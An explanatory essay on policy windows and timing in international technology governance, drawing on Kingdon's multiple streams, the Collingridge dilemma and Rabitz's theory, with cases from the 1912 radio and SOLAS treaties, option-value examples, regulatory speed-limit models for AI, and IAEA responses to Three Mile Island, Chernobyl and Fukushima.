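# Policy windows and timing in international technology governance

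## What is a policy window, and why does timing matter for international technology rules?

International technology governance is the body of rules, organisations and regular consultations through which states try to manage technologies whose benefits or dangers cross borders. States have negotiated over atomic weapons, nuclear reactors, outer space, the deep seabed, chemicals that destroy ozone and, most recently, artificial intelligence. Some negotiations began before anyone had built the technology, others while it was spreading or after it had done visible harm. Timing matters because it affects what governments know about a technology and what they would have to give up to restrain it.

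A policy window is a limited period in which a recognised problem, a workable proposal and favourable politics coincide, making a major change of rules possible. It often opens when an accident, crisis, discovery or demonstration suddenly draws political attention to a problem. The idea comes from the American political scientist John Kingdon, who asked in his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* why the United States federal government acts on some problems and ignores others.

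### Kingdon's three streams

Kingdon treated problems, proposals and politics as three separate streams of activity, which can run in any order and usually run at different speeds (Cairney and Zahariadis, 2016, *Multiple streams analysis*). He rejected the textbook picture of government, in which a minister notices a problem, officials work out the options, and the minister picks the best one.

Attention to problems shifts quickly and unpredictably. Policymakers take seriously only a few of the many problems they could consider, and even a major disaster may lose attention unless it confirms a worry people already had. Cairney and Zahariadis add that attention may last only when policymakers know that a solution exists.

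Researchers, officials, legislative staff and interest groups circulate and revise proposals, often for years, in a process Kingdon called "softening". The ideas that survive are technically feasible, tolerably cheap, and acceptable to both specialists and elected politicians. Attention may move on before anyone can draft a solution from scratch, so a draft generally has to exist before that attention arrives.

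The politics stream consists of the public mood, pressure from organised interests and changes of government, which create the motive and opportunity to act. Kingdon called the people who join the streams "policy entrepreneurs". They have a favourite proposal ready and wait for a problem to attach it to. Most windows close before anyone joins the streams.

American policy on artificial intelligence is a small example of streams failing to meet. In *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, Schiff (2023) analysed 63 federal strategy documents from 2016 to 2020. Policymakers frequently acknowledged ethical concerns in these documents but often attached no specific policy to them. Schiff tentatively suggests that the available remedies seemed technically unready or clashed with prevailing values. On this reading, policymakers had recognised a problem but lacked a proposal that had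 been refined and made acceptable.

The framework is popular but somewhat loose. *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, by DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, counts 334 journal articles that applied it between 2014 and 2022, and repeats an earlier review's complaint that scholars use Kingdon's vocabulary without sharing his definitions. Analysts also tend to identify a window only after a rule has passed. The three streams are therefore safer to use for sorting causes than for making predictions.

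### From one government to many

Kingdon built his account for a single national government. A law passed by Congress binds even the people who opposed it. No comparable body exists between states, and a government can generally decline a treaty it dislikes. An international window therefore requires several national windows to be open at once, each affected by its own country's elections, industries and scandals. Rietig (2021) argues in *Multilevel reinforcing dynamics* that scholars still apply the framework mostly to one level of government at a time and so miss how the levels affect each other. In Rietig's account of climate policy, European energy measures shaped the global agenda, global commitments then strengthened the case for further European measures, and both helped to bring about the Paris Agreement of 2015. National windows can therefore open together because one helps to open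 another, and not only by luck.

International agreement also takes more steps than a domestic law:

- **Agenda-setting:** enough governments accept that a problem needs a common answer, and some forum takes it up.
- **Negotiation:** delegates settle a text.
- **Signature:** governments endorse the text, usually without yet being bound by it.
- **Ratification:** each state gives its formal consent, often after a vote in its legislature.
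- **Entry into force:** the treaty becomes legally binding on the states that have joined, usually after a set number of ratifications.

A window can close at any of these steps. The naval powers negotiated the Declaration of London, a code of maritime law in wartime, in 1908 and 1909, but not all of their governments ratified it and it never took effect. Even successful treaties take time. The current convention on safety at sea dates from 1 November 1974 and entered into force on 25 May 1980, according to the IMO's *International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS), 1974*. (The IMO is the International Maritime Organization, the United Nations agency for shipping.)

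Governments can adopt international rules faster by choosing a weaker instrument. A binding agreement is a treaty or protocol that creates legal obligations for the states that join it. Soft law consists of declarations, guidelines and codes that states accept without legal obligation. *A theory of international technology regulation* (Rabitz, 2025) lists the usual forms of soft law for new technologies: political declarations, decisions by the governing bodies of international organisations, recommendations and technical guidelines. The Option Space, a blog on AI governance, notes that the AI safety summit Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in 2023 ended with a political declaration. Soft law needs no ratification, so governments can adopt it during a policy window too short for a treaty. However, a state can later ignore it without breaking the law.

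### What waiting teaches, and what it costs

Governments can prepare for a policy window by having a draft ready, but an early draft may rest on very little knowledge. The British scholar David Collingridge described this problem in 1980. The Collingridge dilemma, as it is now called, holds that a technology is easy to steer only while its effects are unknown. *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) retells his example of the motor car. In 1908 the car's design and use were easy to change, but nobody could foresee its effect on the air. By the time that effect was plain, change had become difficult.

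The dilemma describes a tendency with many exceptions. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, points out that new machines often cause familiar kinds of harm. Their energy use, exhaust and waste follow known physics and chemistry, so regulators can anticipate some of the damage before the machines spread. The article also notes that industrial democracies have had considerable success in limiting such risks since the 1970s. Rabitz builds on the dilemma to argue that early international rules tend to be weak and late ones narrow.

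Capability asymmetry is the unequal ability of states to build, use or withhold a technology. Capability includes expertise and patents as well as factories and laboratories. A state that holds most of a technology has different interests from one that will mainly live with its effects, and the balance between them may shift while governments wait.

The cost of correction is the extra money and effort needed to change a technology, undo its harm or amend its rules after it has spread, compared with acting earlier. Collingridge advised keeping this cost low by preferring decisions whose mistakes come to light quickly and are easy to reverse. Croy objects that someone who could not foresee air pollution in 1908 could not have estimated the cost of monitoring it either, so the advice is hardest to follow at the stage for which Collingridge designed it. Croy concludes that planners need at least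 some ability to predict, and that in practice they usually have it.

### The *Titanic* and the rules that followed

The liner *Titanic* sank on 15 April 1912. More than 800 passengers and 688 crew died, according to HM Coastguard's *How the loss of RMS Titanic changed safety at sea*. Two international treaties followed within two years, one on radio and one on ship safety. They fared very differently, in good part because of what governments had prepared before the ship sailed.

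In 1902, Prince Heinrich of Prussia tried to send a telegram by radio from a German liner to thank President Theodore Roosevelt. A shore station staffed by Marconi employees did not accept it. The Marconi Company let its stations communicate only with other Marconi stations, except in emergencies. Germany called a preliminary conference in 1903 and a full one in 1906, where 27 states signed a radio convention.

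The Berlin convention, reproduced in the Government Printing Office's *International Radio Telegraph Convention of Berlin* (1912), already obliged radio stations to give absolute priority to distress calls from ships. It also required ships and shore stations to exchange messages whatever make of equipment they used. In a supplementary agreement, 21 of the 27 states extended this duty to messages between ships. Britain, Italy and Japan were among the six that did not join. Each conference had to fix the time and place of the next, so governments were already due to meet in London in June 1912.

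They had also begun to send in proposals. Australia wanted every ship to communicate with every other regardless of radio system, and wanted ships whose radios ran on the vessel's own dynamos to carry a reserve battery good for six hours of distress calls. The Government Printing Office dated its booklet only "1912", so Australia may have written before or after the sinking. But Italy explained in its submission that it had left out details because the conference would not meet until June 1912, which suggests it wrote well in advance. The United States had meanwhile acted alone. A 1910 law required certain ocean-going ships leaving its ports to carry radio equipment and a qualified operator.

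The streams then came together quickly. The sinking and the public inquiries into it supplied the problem. The Marconigraph's *The International Conference* (1912), a report in a wireless trade magazine, said discussion of radio in maritime disasters had "greatly stimulated" public interest in the London meeting. The Berlin convention and the filed proposals supplied the drafts. The politics shifted on or shortly before 13 June, nine days after the conference opened, when the Press Association's *Wireless Telegraphy* reported that Britain and its dominions, Italy and Japan had accepted the rule on messages between ships.

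Delegates signed the revised convention on 5 July, less than twelve weeks after the sinking. ITU's *International Radiotelegraph Conference (London, 1912)*, a page by the UN telecommunications agency, records that the conference fully recognized free communication between systems and strengthened measures for safety at sea. Certain ships now had to keep a continuous radio watch.

The sinking more plausibly explains the new watch-keeping duties and the speed with which the remaining states gave way than the conference itself or the ship-to-ship rule. The conference would have met anyway, and most of the Berlin signatories had accepted that rule six years earlier. Even the sinking's effect on the remaining states is uncertain. Italy had told the Berlin conference that it could not ratify until its contracts with Marconi ended, and an obstacle like that could have ended without the disaster.

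There was no earlier convention on ship safety to revise. Delegates from 13 countries met in London in November 1913 and signed a text on 20 January 1914, as The National Archives' *The Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS)* recounts. Lord Mersey, who led the British delegation, had also headed the British inquiry into the sinking, so he comes closest in this case to being one of Kingdon's entrepreneurs. The convention required lifeboats and lifejackets for everyone on board, regular inspections, crew drills, continuous radio watches on larger classes of ship, and an international patrol to warn of ice.

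War broke out about six months later. Only Britain, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Sweden ratified the convention. Britain did so on 30 December 1914 with a note from the foreign secretary, Edward Grey, reserving the right to delay enforcing some provisions until the fighting ended. States agreed a second version in 1929, and it entered into force in 1933, according to Ships & Ports' *The International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea*.

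| Step | Radio convention | Safety convention |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier international work | Conferences in 1903 and 1906, convention in force from 1908 | No earlier convention |
| Negotiation | 4 June to 5 July 1912 | November 1913 to 20 January 1914 |
| Signature | 5 July 1912 | 20 January 1914 |
| British ratification | Deposited 2 June 1913 | 30 December 1914, with a reservation |
| Entry into force | 1 July 1913 | Never took full effect; successor in force in 1933 |

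The date of the British radio ratification comes from His Majesty's Stationery Office's *International Radiotelegraph Convention* (1913). By then the United States had also ratified the older Berlin convention, which its delegates had signed in 1906. A 1912 article on earlyradiohistory.us reports that the Senate had only just approved it.

The radio delegates started from an existing text and finished a year before the war. The safety delegates started later and had no such text, and their treaty was still waiting for ratifications when political conditions changed. This comparison can't prove a general rule, since it involves only two treaties and the safety convention covered far more ground than the radio one.

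### Three questions about timing

Arguments about when to regulate a technology often conflate three questions: when agreement is possible, when it is wise, and when it still makes a difference.

Whether states can agree depends on their politics. Britain, Italy and Japan stayed out of the ship-to-ship rule in 1906 but accepted it in June 1912, although the case for letting ships communicate with each other had stayed much the same.

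Whether it is wise to agree on rules early depends on what negotiators know. In 1906, the Berlin delegates set 300 metres as the normal wavelength for ships and limited transmitters to one kilowatt in ordinary conditions. Before the London conference, Austria reported that most ships' stations now worked at 600 metres and that most modern merchant ships had two-kilowatt sets. Britain explained that the longer wavelength reached further. The delegates had been able to agree on these details in Berlin but, in hindsight, did so too early. The mistake was easy to correct because the next conference was already scheduled. Italy, by contrast, asked the London conference to take up radio on airships and aeroplanes but proposed no precise rules, on the ground that practical experience would supply the missing information.

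Whether a late agreement can make a difference depends on the state of the technology and the harm it does. Old ships can be fitted with lifeboats and are eventually scrapped, so a safety convention that took effect in 1933 could still protect people who sailed afterwards. A late rule helps much less when the damage is permanent or the danger comes from knowledge that many states already have.

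## Why is it hard to agree early and hard to change course late?

Even a single world government would face the Collingridge dilemma. Separate states face a further problem, because the conditions for bargaining also change as a technology ages. Rabitz, a political scientist at Vilnius University, combined the two problems in a theory published in the *Review of International Studies* in 2025. According to the theory, states can agree on little while a technology is new, and by the time they can agree on more, they can do little to change the technology.

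### Why early agreements are shallow

Rabitz assumes that states cooperate when they expect to gain from it. States would be better off with a common rule for a new technology, but each has reasons to hold out for a different rule or leave the effort to others. This collective action problem usually produces a shallow agreement, with few precise or binding obligations.

States find it hard to agree partly because their technological capabilities are unequal. When a technology benefits the states that own it and harms their neighbours, the owners want rules that let them keep using it, and the neighbours want rules that stop the harm. The more unevenly the technology is spread among states, the further apart their demands will be. For example, governments with strong agricultural biotechnology industries want rules that don't restrict exports of genetically modified food, while governments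 with weak ones prefer precaution. The positions reverse for a service that everyone can use, such as disaster warnings from satellites, because the owners bear the costs and other states mostly enjoy the benefits.

Uncertainty about the technology also makes early agreement hard. Governments may not know what harm it can do, whether it can work at scale, or whether it will be profitable. They therefore struggle to estimate what a rule would cost them, and governments with different information reach different estimates. Reluctant governments can also use unsettled science as a pretext for not joining an agreement.

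Capability gaps between countries tend to narrow over time as companies transfer the technology abroad and other countries copy it. Rabitz treats this as a general tendency, though its pace varies between technologies. Uncertainty also shrinks as research and experience answer some of the open questions. If nothing else changed, governments would do well to wait until they could reach a stronger agreement.

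### Why late agreements change little

Lock-in occurs when investments, institutions, habits and existing rules make it hard to change course. In a short summary of the theory, Rabitz gives the example of the electric vehicle, which starts as just a vehicle and gradually becomes tied to infrastructure, interest groups and organisational routines. A government that wants something different then has to change all of these as well.

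Early international rules add to lock-in. When governments later negotiate a treaty, they usually build on the guidelines they adopted when agreement was difficult, which officials already know how to apply and companies already follow. In Rabitz's terms, the treaty hardens these guidelines, making them binding but leaving most of their content unchanged.

| | New technology | Mature technology |
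|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty about effects | High | Lower |
| Capability asymmetry | Wide | Narrower |
| Lock-in | Slight | Strong |
| Likely agreement | Soft law with few obligations | Binding law close to the earlier soft law |

Rabitz does not identify a good moment to act between the early and late stages, and the theory gives no general reason to expect one. Such a moment would exist only if knowledge and capability spread faster than lock-in builds up. Where companies build expensive infrastructure before anyone understands its effects, governments could go straight from too early to too late.

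### Synthetic biology and nuclear safety

Rabitz illustrates the theory with a mature technology and a new one, synthetic biology, which is the design or re-engineering of living things. It ranges from building genomes to altering entire wild species. Rabitz sees no lock-in yet because synthetic biology's products are reaching the market only slowly and it has no united industry lobby.

The international response has been shallow. The World Health Organization has issued non-binding guidelines on genetically modified mosquitoes. Parties to the Biological Weapons Convention have discussed possible hostile uses at their review conferences but have not agreed on specific rules. Parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity have adopted several non-binding decisions, which mostly repeat existing commitments. When Rabitz was writing, there were almost no international standards for assessing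 the risks and hardly any dedicated arrangements for sharing the technology with poorer countries.

Both early obstacles to agreement appear in synthetic biology. Negotiators have struggled to define the field and distinguish it from older genetic engineering. Research is concentrated in China and a handful of industrialised countries. States with little research capacity have asked for access to the technology or protection from its risks, while the United States has resisted rules that might weaken its companies' intellectual property or require heavy risk assessments.

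Nuclear power is a mature technology. The United States, Britain, France and the Soviet Union built the first nuclear power reactors in the 1950s. By 2024 reactors were operating in 32 countries, although half of the reactors were in China, France and the United States. Governments had also learned that permanent waste storage was difficult, that nuclear electricity struggled to compete on price, and that engineers could not eliminate the risk of an accident.

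Over the same period, voluntary safety rules became binding. The 1980 convention on protecting nuclear material gave legal force to guidance that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had issued in the 1970s. The 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety did the same for non-binding technical provisions, and Rabitz sees the same pattern in a 1997 convention on spent fuel and radioactive waste. Even the two conventions that followed the 1986 Chernobyl disaster mostly made existing guidance binding. But the 1994 convention remained vague about closing unsafe reactors and weak on reporting, review and compliance. Rabitz attributes this to lock-in, since nuclear power had close links to armed forces, universities and national funding agencies, and the IAEA existed partly to promote it.

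The nuclear record doesn't fit the theory perfectly, because states made binding law on liability for nuclear damage despite uncertainty and unequal capacities. Rabitz's own list of early agreements includes conventions on the subject from 1960 and 1963, when few countries had power reactors.

Rabitz chose the two cases as typical examples of a new and a mature technology, so they illustrate how the theory might work more than they test it, and two cases are too few to show how often it does. Synthetic biology has also been through only the first half of the process, so the claim that its weak rules will harden without changing is still a forecast.

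Rabitz also relies on counterfactual claims, such as that states would have created stronger oversight of nuclear power if there had been no lock-in. Several legal scholars think stronger oversight would be better, but that doesn't show that lock-in prevented it. Governments may dislike giving outsiders authority over their power stations, in which case they would have resisted strong oversight in 1960 as much as in 1994. A better test would compare mature technologies that raise similar worries about sovereignty but differ in how locked in they are.

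Rabitz accepts that states can sometimes escape this tendency. For instance, they can trade concessions on unrelated subjects, so that a state that loses from a technology rule gains elsewhere. Such packages are harder to negotiate, and suitable trades may not exist.

### Can ignorance help states agree?

Early uncertainty may make agreement easier. The economists Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan developed this argument for constitutions in *The Reason of Rules* (1985). People find it hard to predict how a general, long-lasting rule will affect them, so they have a reason to choose one they could live with whether they win or lose. A dairy farmer, for example, may fight a cut in milk price supports but accept a rule against political interference in all prices, because the overall effect on the farm is hard to work out.

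Brennan and Buchanan called this condition the "veil of uncertainty". Oran Young, a political scientist who studies environmental agreements, applied the idea to international relations. In *Political leadership and regime formation* (1991), he distinguishes it from the philosopher John Rawls's better-known "veil of ignorance", a thought experiment in which people do not know their own place in society. Behind a veil of uncertainty, people know who they are but struggle to predict how an institution will affect their interests over time, a position real governments can be in.

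The idea is part of what Young calls institutional bargaining, which he proposed in *The politics of international regime formation* (1989) as an alternative to existing theories of cooperation. Many bargaining models assume that the parties know the possible outcomes from the start and haggle over them. In institutional bargaining, governments do not know all the possible outcomes, so they spend part of their effort looking for arrangements that benefit everyone. In *The Study of International Regimes*, Levy, Young and Zürn accept that some agreements fit this description, while others are deals between states that have a clear idea of what each stands to gain.

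Suppose ten states consider a rule that will bring five of them a gain of 10 each and the other five a loss of 6 each. Behind the veil, no state knows which group it will fall into, so each expects a gain of 2 (half of 10 minus half of 6), and all ten may sign. Once they know, the five that would lose will refuse, although the rule's total benefit is the same.

Economists have found a similar effect in formal models of environmental treaties. According to Finus and Pintassilgo (2012), in *International environmental agreements under uncertainty*, Na and Shin showed that a veil of uncertainty can help agreements that have no outside enforcer. Later papers also found that learning could do harm. As Finus and Pintassilgo (2013) point out in *The role of uncertainty and learning for the success of international climate agreements*, the result surprised people because uncertainty is a common excuse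 for inaction.

Learning does not have to ruin the deal if the winners can compensate the losers. In a working paper version of their 2012 article, Finus and Pintassilgo (2010) propose payments between states that reduce the harm from learning and may even make learning helpful. In the example above, each winner could pay one loser 7. The winners would keep 3 and the losers would come out 1 ahead, so all ten would again have a reason to sign. The payments require states to agree on who won and by how much, and to trust that the money will arrive.

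Rabitz and Young partly discuss different kinds of ignorance. Rabitz mainly considers governments that don't know what a technology will do, and so can't tell whether a rule is worth having. Young's veil of uncertainty helps governments agree when they can see that a rule would bring an overall benefit but not how that benefit would be divided among them. Early agreement should therefore be easiest when states understand the technology fairly well and have roughly equal chances of leading in it. Levy, Young and Zürn mention rough parity among the parties as a condition that deserves further study.

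When some states are much more capable than others in a technology, states can see very early how an agreement would affect them. The United States could see that its companies were well placed in synthetic biology without knowing how the field would develop. Similarly, Italy's contracts with Marconi made it quite clear in the 1906 radio negotiations what it stood to lose from open communication. Rabitz's pessimism seems better founded in such cases.

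Early negotiators may do better with general duties than with technical limits, even though general duties constrain behaviour less. A duty to consult, share information or settle disputes peacefully could help or hurt almost any state over several decades, whereas a limit on a particular machine's power has obvious winners and losers. An early agreement is not necessarily wise, however, because states that are unsure how a rule will affect them can all accept one that turns out badly for everyone.

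### When waiting pays

If governments can agree only on a poor rule today, they may prefer to wait. Option value is the gain from keeping a choice open until more is known. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, developed the idea in 1974 for irreversible decisions such as building on wild land. A developer who waits can still build next year, but the original landscape cannot be restored after building. Comparing only the average gains and losses of building today therefore makes building look better than it is.

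Suppose a government must decide whether to deploy a new technology. It thinks the technology is safe with probability 0.7 and harmful with probability 0.3. Deployment yields 20 if the technology is safe and loses 40 if it is harmful, and nobody can undo the harm. Deploying now is worth

0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 40 = 2.

A government that never deploys gets zero, so deployment looks slightly worthwhile.

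Now suppose that waiting a year reduces the benefit from 20 to 17, but reveals whether the technology is safe. The government will deploy if the news is good and otherwise do nothing. Waiting is worth

0.7 × 17 − 0.3 × 0 = 11.9.

That is 9.9 more than deploying now. The government gives up 2.1 on average because the benefit comes late, but it avoids an expected loss of 12.

The result depends on what the government can learn during the year. If it can learn the truth only by deploying, it will know no more in a year than it knows today. Deploying then would be worth 0.7 × 17 − 0.3 × 40, or −0.1, so it would do slightly better never to deploy. Waiting is therefore worth about zero, and deploying at once is the better choice.

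Most real cases fall in between. If waiting a year has some chance of revealing the truth and otherwise provides no information, the value of waiting is 11.9 times that chance. Waiting is then better than deploying now if the chance is above about 17 percent, so a fairly small chance of learning the truth can justify a delay when the possible harm is large and permanent.

If the government could withdraw the technology quickly enough to limit the loss to 5 instead of 40, deploying now would be worth 0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 5, or 12.5, which is more than the 11.9 from waiting. With these numbers, waiting is better only if the loss would exceed 7. Option value is therefore a much stronger reason to delay irreversible steps than reversible ones.

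### Delaying the technology or delaying the rules

"Wait and see" can mean holding back a technology while governments study it, or holding back rules while companies and armies deploy it. Under the second policy, lock-in continues to build as deployment goes on. In the worked example, a government following the second policy has chosen to deploy now, whether or not it thinks of itself as waiting.

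Option value is a reason to delay whichever step is harder to reverse. An engineered organism that spreads through a wild population may be impossible to recall, whereas governments could lift a temporary ban on its release fairly easily. An early ban therefore preserves more choice than an early release, but the case for it still depends on governments using the time to learn something.

When a technology is easy to withdraw but a treaty is hard to amend, negotiators might reasonably let trials continue and postpone detailed limits. Detailed limits on an experimental device could otherwise stay in force after the knowledge behind them is out of date. The outdated wavelength in the Berlin radio convention was a milder case, because the next conference could change it.

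If Rabitz is right, even soft law is harder to reverse than its legal status suggests. If companies have built products around a guideline and later negotiators use it as their starting text, it will be hard to drop. An early guideline can still be worth having, provided governments consider which future choices it may rule out.

### Limiting the speed of deployment

The choice between deploying and waiting is often too stark. Governments can also allow a small deployment first. Return to the worked example, and suppose the government deploys at one-tenth of full scale for a year. If the technology is harmful, it loses 4 and stops. If it is safe, it gets a tenth of the benefit on time (2) and the rest a year late (15.3), for a total of 17.3. The trial is worth

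0.7 × 17.3 − 0.3 × 4 = 10.91.

Limited deployment is nearly as good as waiting for certain knowledge and far better than full deployment, but it works only if the danger shows up at small scale.

The economists Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) study this choice in a general model in *Technology Speed Limits*. Society can learn about a technology by expanding its use or by waiting while use stays at its present scale. Expanding use risks irreversible harm, while waiting delays the benefits. The two ways of learning can also interact, since a side effect may appear only after people have used a technology widely for several years.

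In the model, a firm chooses how far to scale up a technology in each period and can never scale it back down. Scaling up helps society if the technology is good and harms society if it is bad. The firm knows at least as much as the regulator but is more willing to take risks, because it bears too little of the harm or captures too much of the gain.

If society's payoff is *v*, the firm's is *g*(*v*), where *g* is increasing and convex, so gains weigh more relative to losses for the firm than for society. Suppose the firm in the worked example receives the full benefit but bears only a tenth of the harm. It values deploying now at 0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 4, or 12.8, and waiting for the truth at 11.9. The firm would therefore deploy now, although society would gain much more by waiting.

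The regulator in the model could use taxes, fixed caps or many other policies. It doesn't know exactly what the firm knows or how strongly the firm favours risk. Koh and Sanguanmoo therefore consider, for each policy, the firm that would produce the worst result for society, and choose the policy whose worst result is least bad.

The answer is an adaptive speed limit, which caps how fast the firm may expand the technology in each period. The regulator sets the cap at the pace it would choose if it were in charge of the technology and had only its own information, and revises it as evidence arrives. The firm pays nothing if it stays within the cap.

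Koh and Sanguanmoo explain the result roughly as follows. In the worst case, the firm knows nothing that the regulator doesn't, so the regulator can do no better than follow its own preferred path. The speed limit guarantees a result at least that good. If the firm chooses to go slower than the limit, it must have seen bad news or a benefit in waiting for more information. Since the firm is more willing to take risks than society is, a reason strong enough to slow the firm down is also a good reason for society to slow down.

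They also show that the regulator has no incentive to abandon the speed limit later. If it did, a firm might expand or hold back to influence the next round of rules. When the technology can take only a finite number of levels, the speed limit is the only policy that gives the best guarantee and that the regulator has no incentive to abandon. The main result still holds if time helps people make the technology safer, for example by developing protective measures, and waiting then becomes more valuable.

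The guarantee holds even when the regulator knows little about the firm, but the regulator still needs a sensible estimate of how likely the technology is to be bad and how much harm it could do. A mistake in that estimate would put the cap in the wrong place. Koh and Sanguanmoo do not say where real limits should be. They judge, with hindsight, that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments was premature, because continued scaling had taught people a great deal without causing significant harm.

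The model's main limitation for international governance is that it has only one regulator. In reality, several states would have to agree on the cap, observe one another's compliance and revise the cap as evidence came in. They might read the evidence differently, and the leading state would usually give up more than the others. The result shows what a well-informed government with authority over every developer should do, but separate governments might not be able to agree to do it.

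A rival outside the regulator's control also limits how long the regulator can usefully delay development. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Gan (2026) models a regulator that promises to keep the monthly risk of losing control of AI below a ceiling and to delay development by no more than 12 months. The time limit reflects an estimate by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped.

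In Gan's scenario, development takes 18 months at full speed and at most 30 with the permitted delay. Researchers would need at least 17.2 months to learn enough to meet the ceiling, even if all the available computing power went into safety research. If their work were less than 57 percent as productive as the scenario assumes, they could not finish within 30 months, and the regulator would have to break one of its promises. These figures are based on the forecasters' judgments, because nobody has measured how quickly safety research reduces this risk.

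Gan treats the rival as a fixed deadline and does not model its decisions. If the rival also agreed to slow down, and each side could check that the other was slowing down, the deadline would move back and both would have more time to learn.

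## Which crises have produced international agreements, and which have not?

Knowledge, capability and lock-in usually change over years, but a triggering event such as a disaster can take only weeks to change what governments will accept. Three nuclear accidents are useful to compare because the IAEA dealt with all of them, but only Chernobyl quickly led to binding agreements.

### Three Mile Island, 1979

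On 28 March 1979, one of the two reactors at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania overheated and its core partly melted. David Fischer's history of the IAEA reports that no significant radiation escaped from the containment structure and that the accident physically injured no one. It still frightened people, and The Option Space reports that around 140,000 left the area. A commission set up by President Carter prompted the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), to reform operator training and emergency planning.

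The accident also led the IAEA's director general, Sigvard Eklund, to recommend two conventions, one on prompt notification of accidents and one on mutual assistance. The agency's Board of Governors turned both down because it thought clear guidelines would be enough. France, West Germany, Canada and Britain stressed, as they often had before, that national authorities were responsible for nuclear safety.

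The Nordic countries had already concluded an assistance agreement with the agency in 1963. Experts then drafted model agreements for other countries, which the agency sent to its members in June 1967 (IAEA Bulletin, 1986). In 1979, governments had an institution and, for assistance at least, a draft, but they had little reason to bind themselves because the accident had not harmed any neighbouring country.

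The Option Space argues that Three Mile Island did not reveal a missing international framework. Fischer's account contradicts this, because Eklund had identified the two gaps that governments filled after Chernobyl, and the Board knew about them but chose a weaker remedy.

The guidelines took several years. IAEA's *Guidelines for Mutual Emergency Assistance Arrangements in Connection with a Nuclear Accident* (1984) covered matters such as who directs a foreign team, who pays for it and who is liable for damage. They did not require any state to request or offer help. For warning neighbouring states, IAEA's *Guidelines on Reportable Events, Integrated Planning and Information Exchange* (1985) advised states to name contact points that would answer at any hour and listed the facts they should pass on. American and Soviet experts took part in the meetings that produced both documents.

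### Chernobyl, 1986

Reactor 4 at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986. Two days later, workers at Sweden's Forsmark power station detected abnormal radiation, and the Soviet government acknowledged the accident only after Sweden demanded an explanation. Soviet authorities evacuated about 116,000 people that year, and 28 people died of acute radiation sickness within three months.

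Fallout spread across much of Europe, but the doses outside the Soviet Union were small. Fischer cites a United Nations estimate that the average dose in the worst-affected European region would be 1.2 millisieverts over 70 years, about half of what people receive from natural sources in one year. Other countries complained more about contaminated food, public alarm and the Soviet government's silence about an accident that affected them. A duty to report accidents directly addressed the complaint about silence.

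On 21 May, less than four weeks after the explosion, the Board asked for two international agreements that took account of the 1984 and 1985 guidelines. Government experts drafted them in July and August. The IAEA's General Conference, which includes all members, adopted both at a special session on 24–26 September, five months after the accident. Fischer calls this a speed record for intergovernmental agreements.

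The 1985 guidelines help to explain why the convention was negotiated so quickly, because they gave delegates an existing test for which accidents to report. They advised states to report an accident if radioactive material had crossed or might cross a border and could be of "radiological safety significance". The Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)* shows that the convention applies much the same test, partly in the same words.

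The conventions also avoided the long wait for ratifications that had stalled the 1914 treaty on safety at sea. The notification convention needed the consent of only three states and entered into force on 27 October 1986 (IAEA, *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*, 1986). The assistance convention followed on 26 February 1987, and Brazil made the first request for help under it that year.

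The Soviet leadership had begun to promote *glasnost*, or openness. Hans Blix, Eklund's successor as IAEA director general, went to Moscow in early May, and at a meeting in August, Soviet experts spoke frankly about most of the reactor's design defects. The Soviet Union already belonged to the IAEA, and The Option Space argues that this made it much more likely to cooperate than if a Western government had called the conference.

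However, both conventions deal mainly with what states do after an accident. The same special session agreed that each country was responsible for the safety of its own nuclear activities, so governments gave up very little control over their reactors. Some also complained that the duty to report a release was loose enough to allow the same delay as at Chernobyl.

There was no binding convention on safety itself until 1994. Its drafters chose not to refer to the IAEA's detailed safety codes because they feared that doing so would make it hard to change standards that would need updating. This suggests that the convention's vagueness, which Rabitz attributes to lock-in, was partly deliberate.

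### Fukushima, 2011

An earthquake and tsunami disabled the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan in March 2011. The accident received the same top severity rating as Chernobyl, but most of the radioactive material drifted over the Pacific, and other countries measured only traces. Yukiya Amano, director general of the International Atomic Energy Agency, called a ministerial conference in June and said "business as usual" was impossible.

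Amano wanted compulsory peer reviews, in which foreign experts examine how a country runs its reactors, and inspections of a tenth of the world's plants within three years. Governments weakened these proposals, mostly because of American pressure, according to diplomats quoted in Energy Daily's *Post Fukushima UN action plan approved*. Reuters' *UN nuclear safety proposals weakened* (2011) reported that by late August, the third draft of the action plan only encouraged states to host review missions.

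The Board adopted the resulting Action Plan on Nuclear Safety in September, and all 151 IAEA members endorsed it, according to IAEA (2012). The plan covered 12 areas, from emergency preparedness to research. However, it gave the agency no power to enforce safety, as Jahn (2011) noted in *Nuclear Agency's Board Adopts Safety Plan*. Germany, France, Switzerland and Canada were among the states that wanted a stronger plan. The United States, India, China and Pakistan opposed compulsory outside checks, according to *IAEA states back post-Fukushima nuclear safety plan* (Eco-Business).

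Governments acted almost as quickly after Fukushima as after Chernobyl, approving a plan in six months, so the difference in outcome does not show that they took Chernobyl more seriously. The proposals in 2011 were more intrusive. Governments had agreed in 1986 to warn their neighbours and arrange help, whereas Amano was asking them to let foreigners inspect their power stations. The Board had decided in 1974 that the IAEA's safety standards would be recommendations, and governments rejected mandatory rules again in the 1980s. By 2011, they had already made the easier duties binding, and the remaining ones were those they had always refused.

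### How an American model spread

Three Mile Island also led to the creation of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which became useful abroad after Chernobyl. In an NRC transcript, INPO's leaders trace it to April and May 1979, when many people in the industry concluded that companies needed a way to help one another focus on safety. American utilities founded INPO that December. It writes operating standards, inspects plants and compares their performance, so that managers of badly run plants face pressure from their peers.

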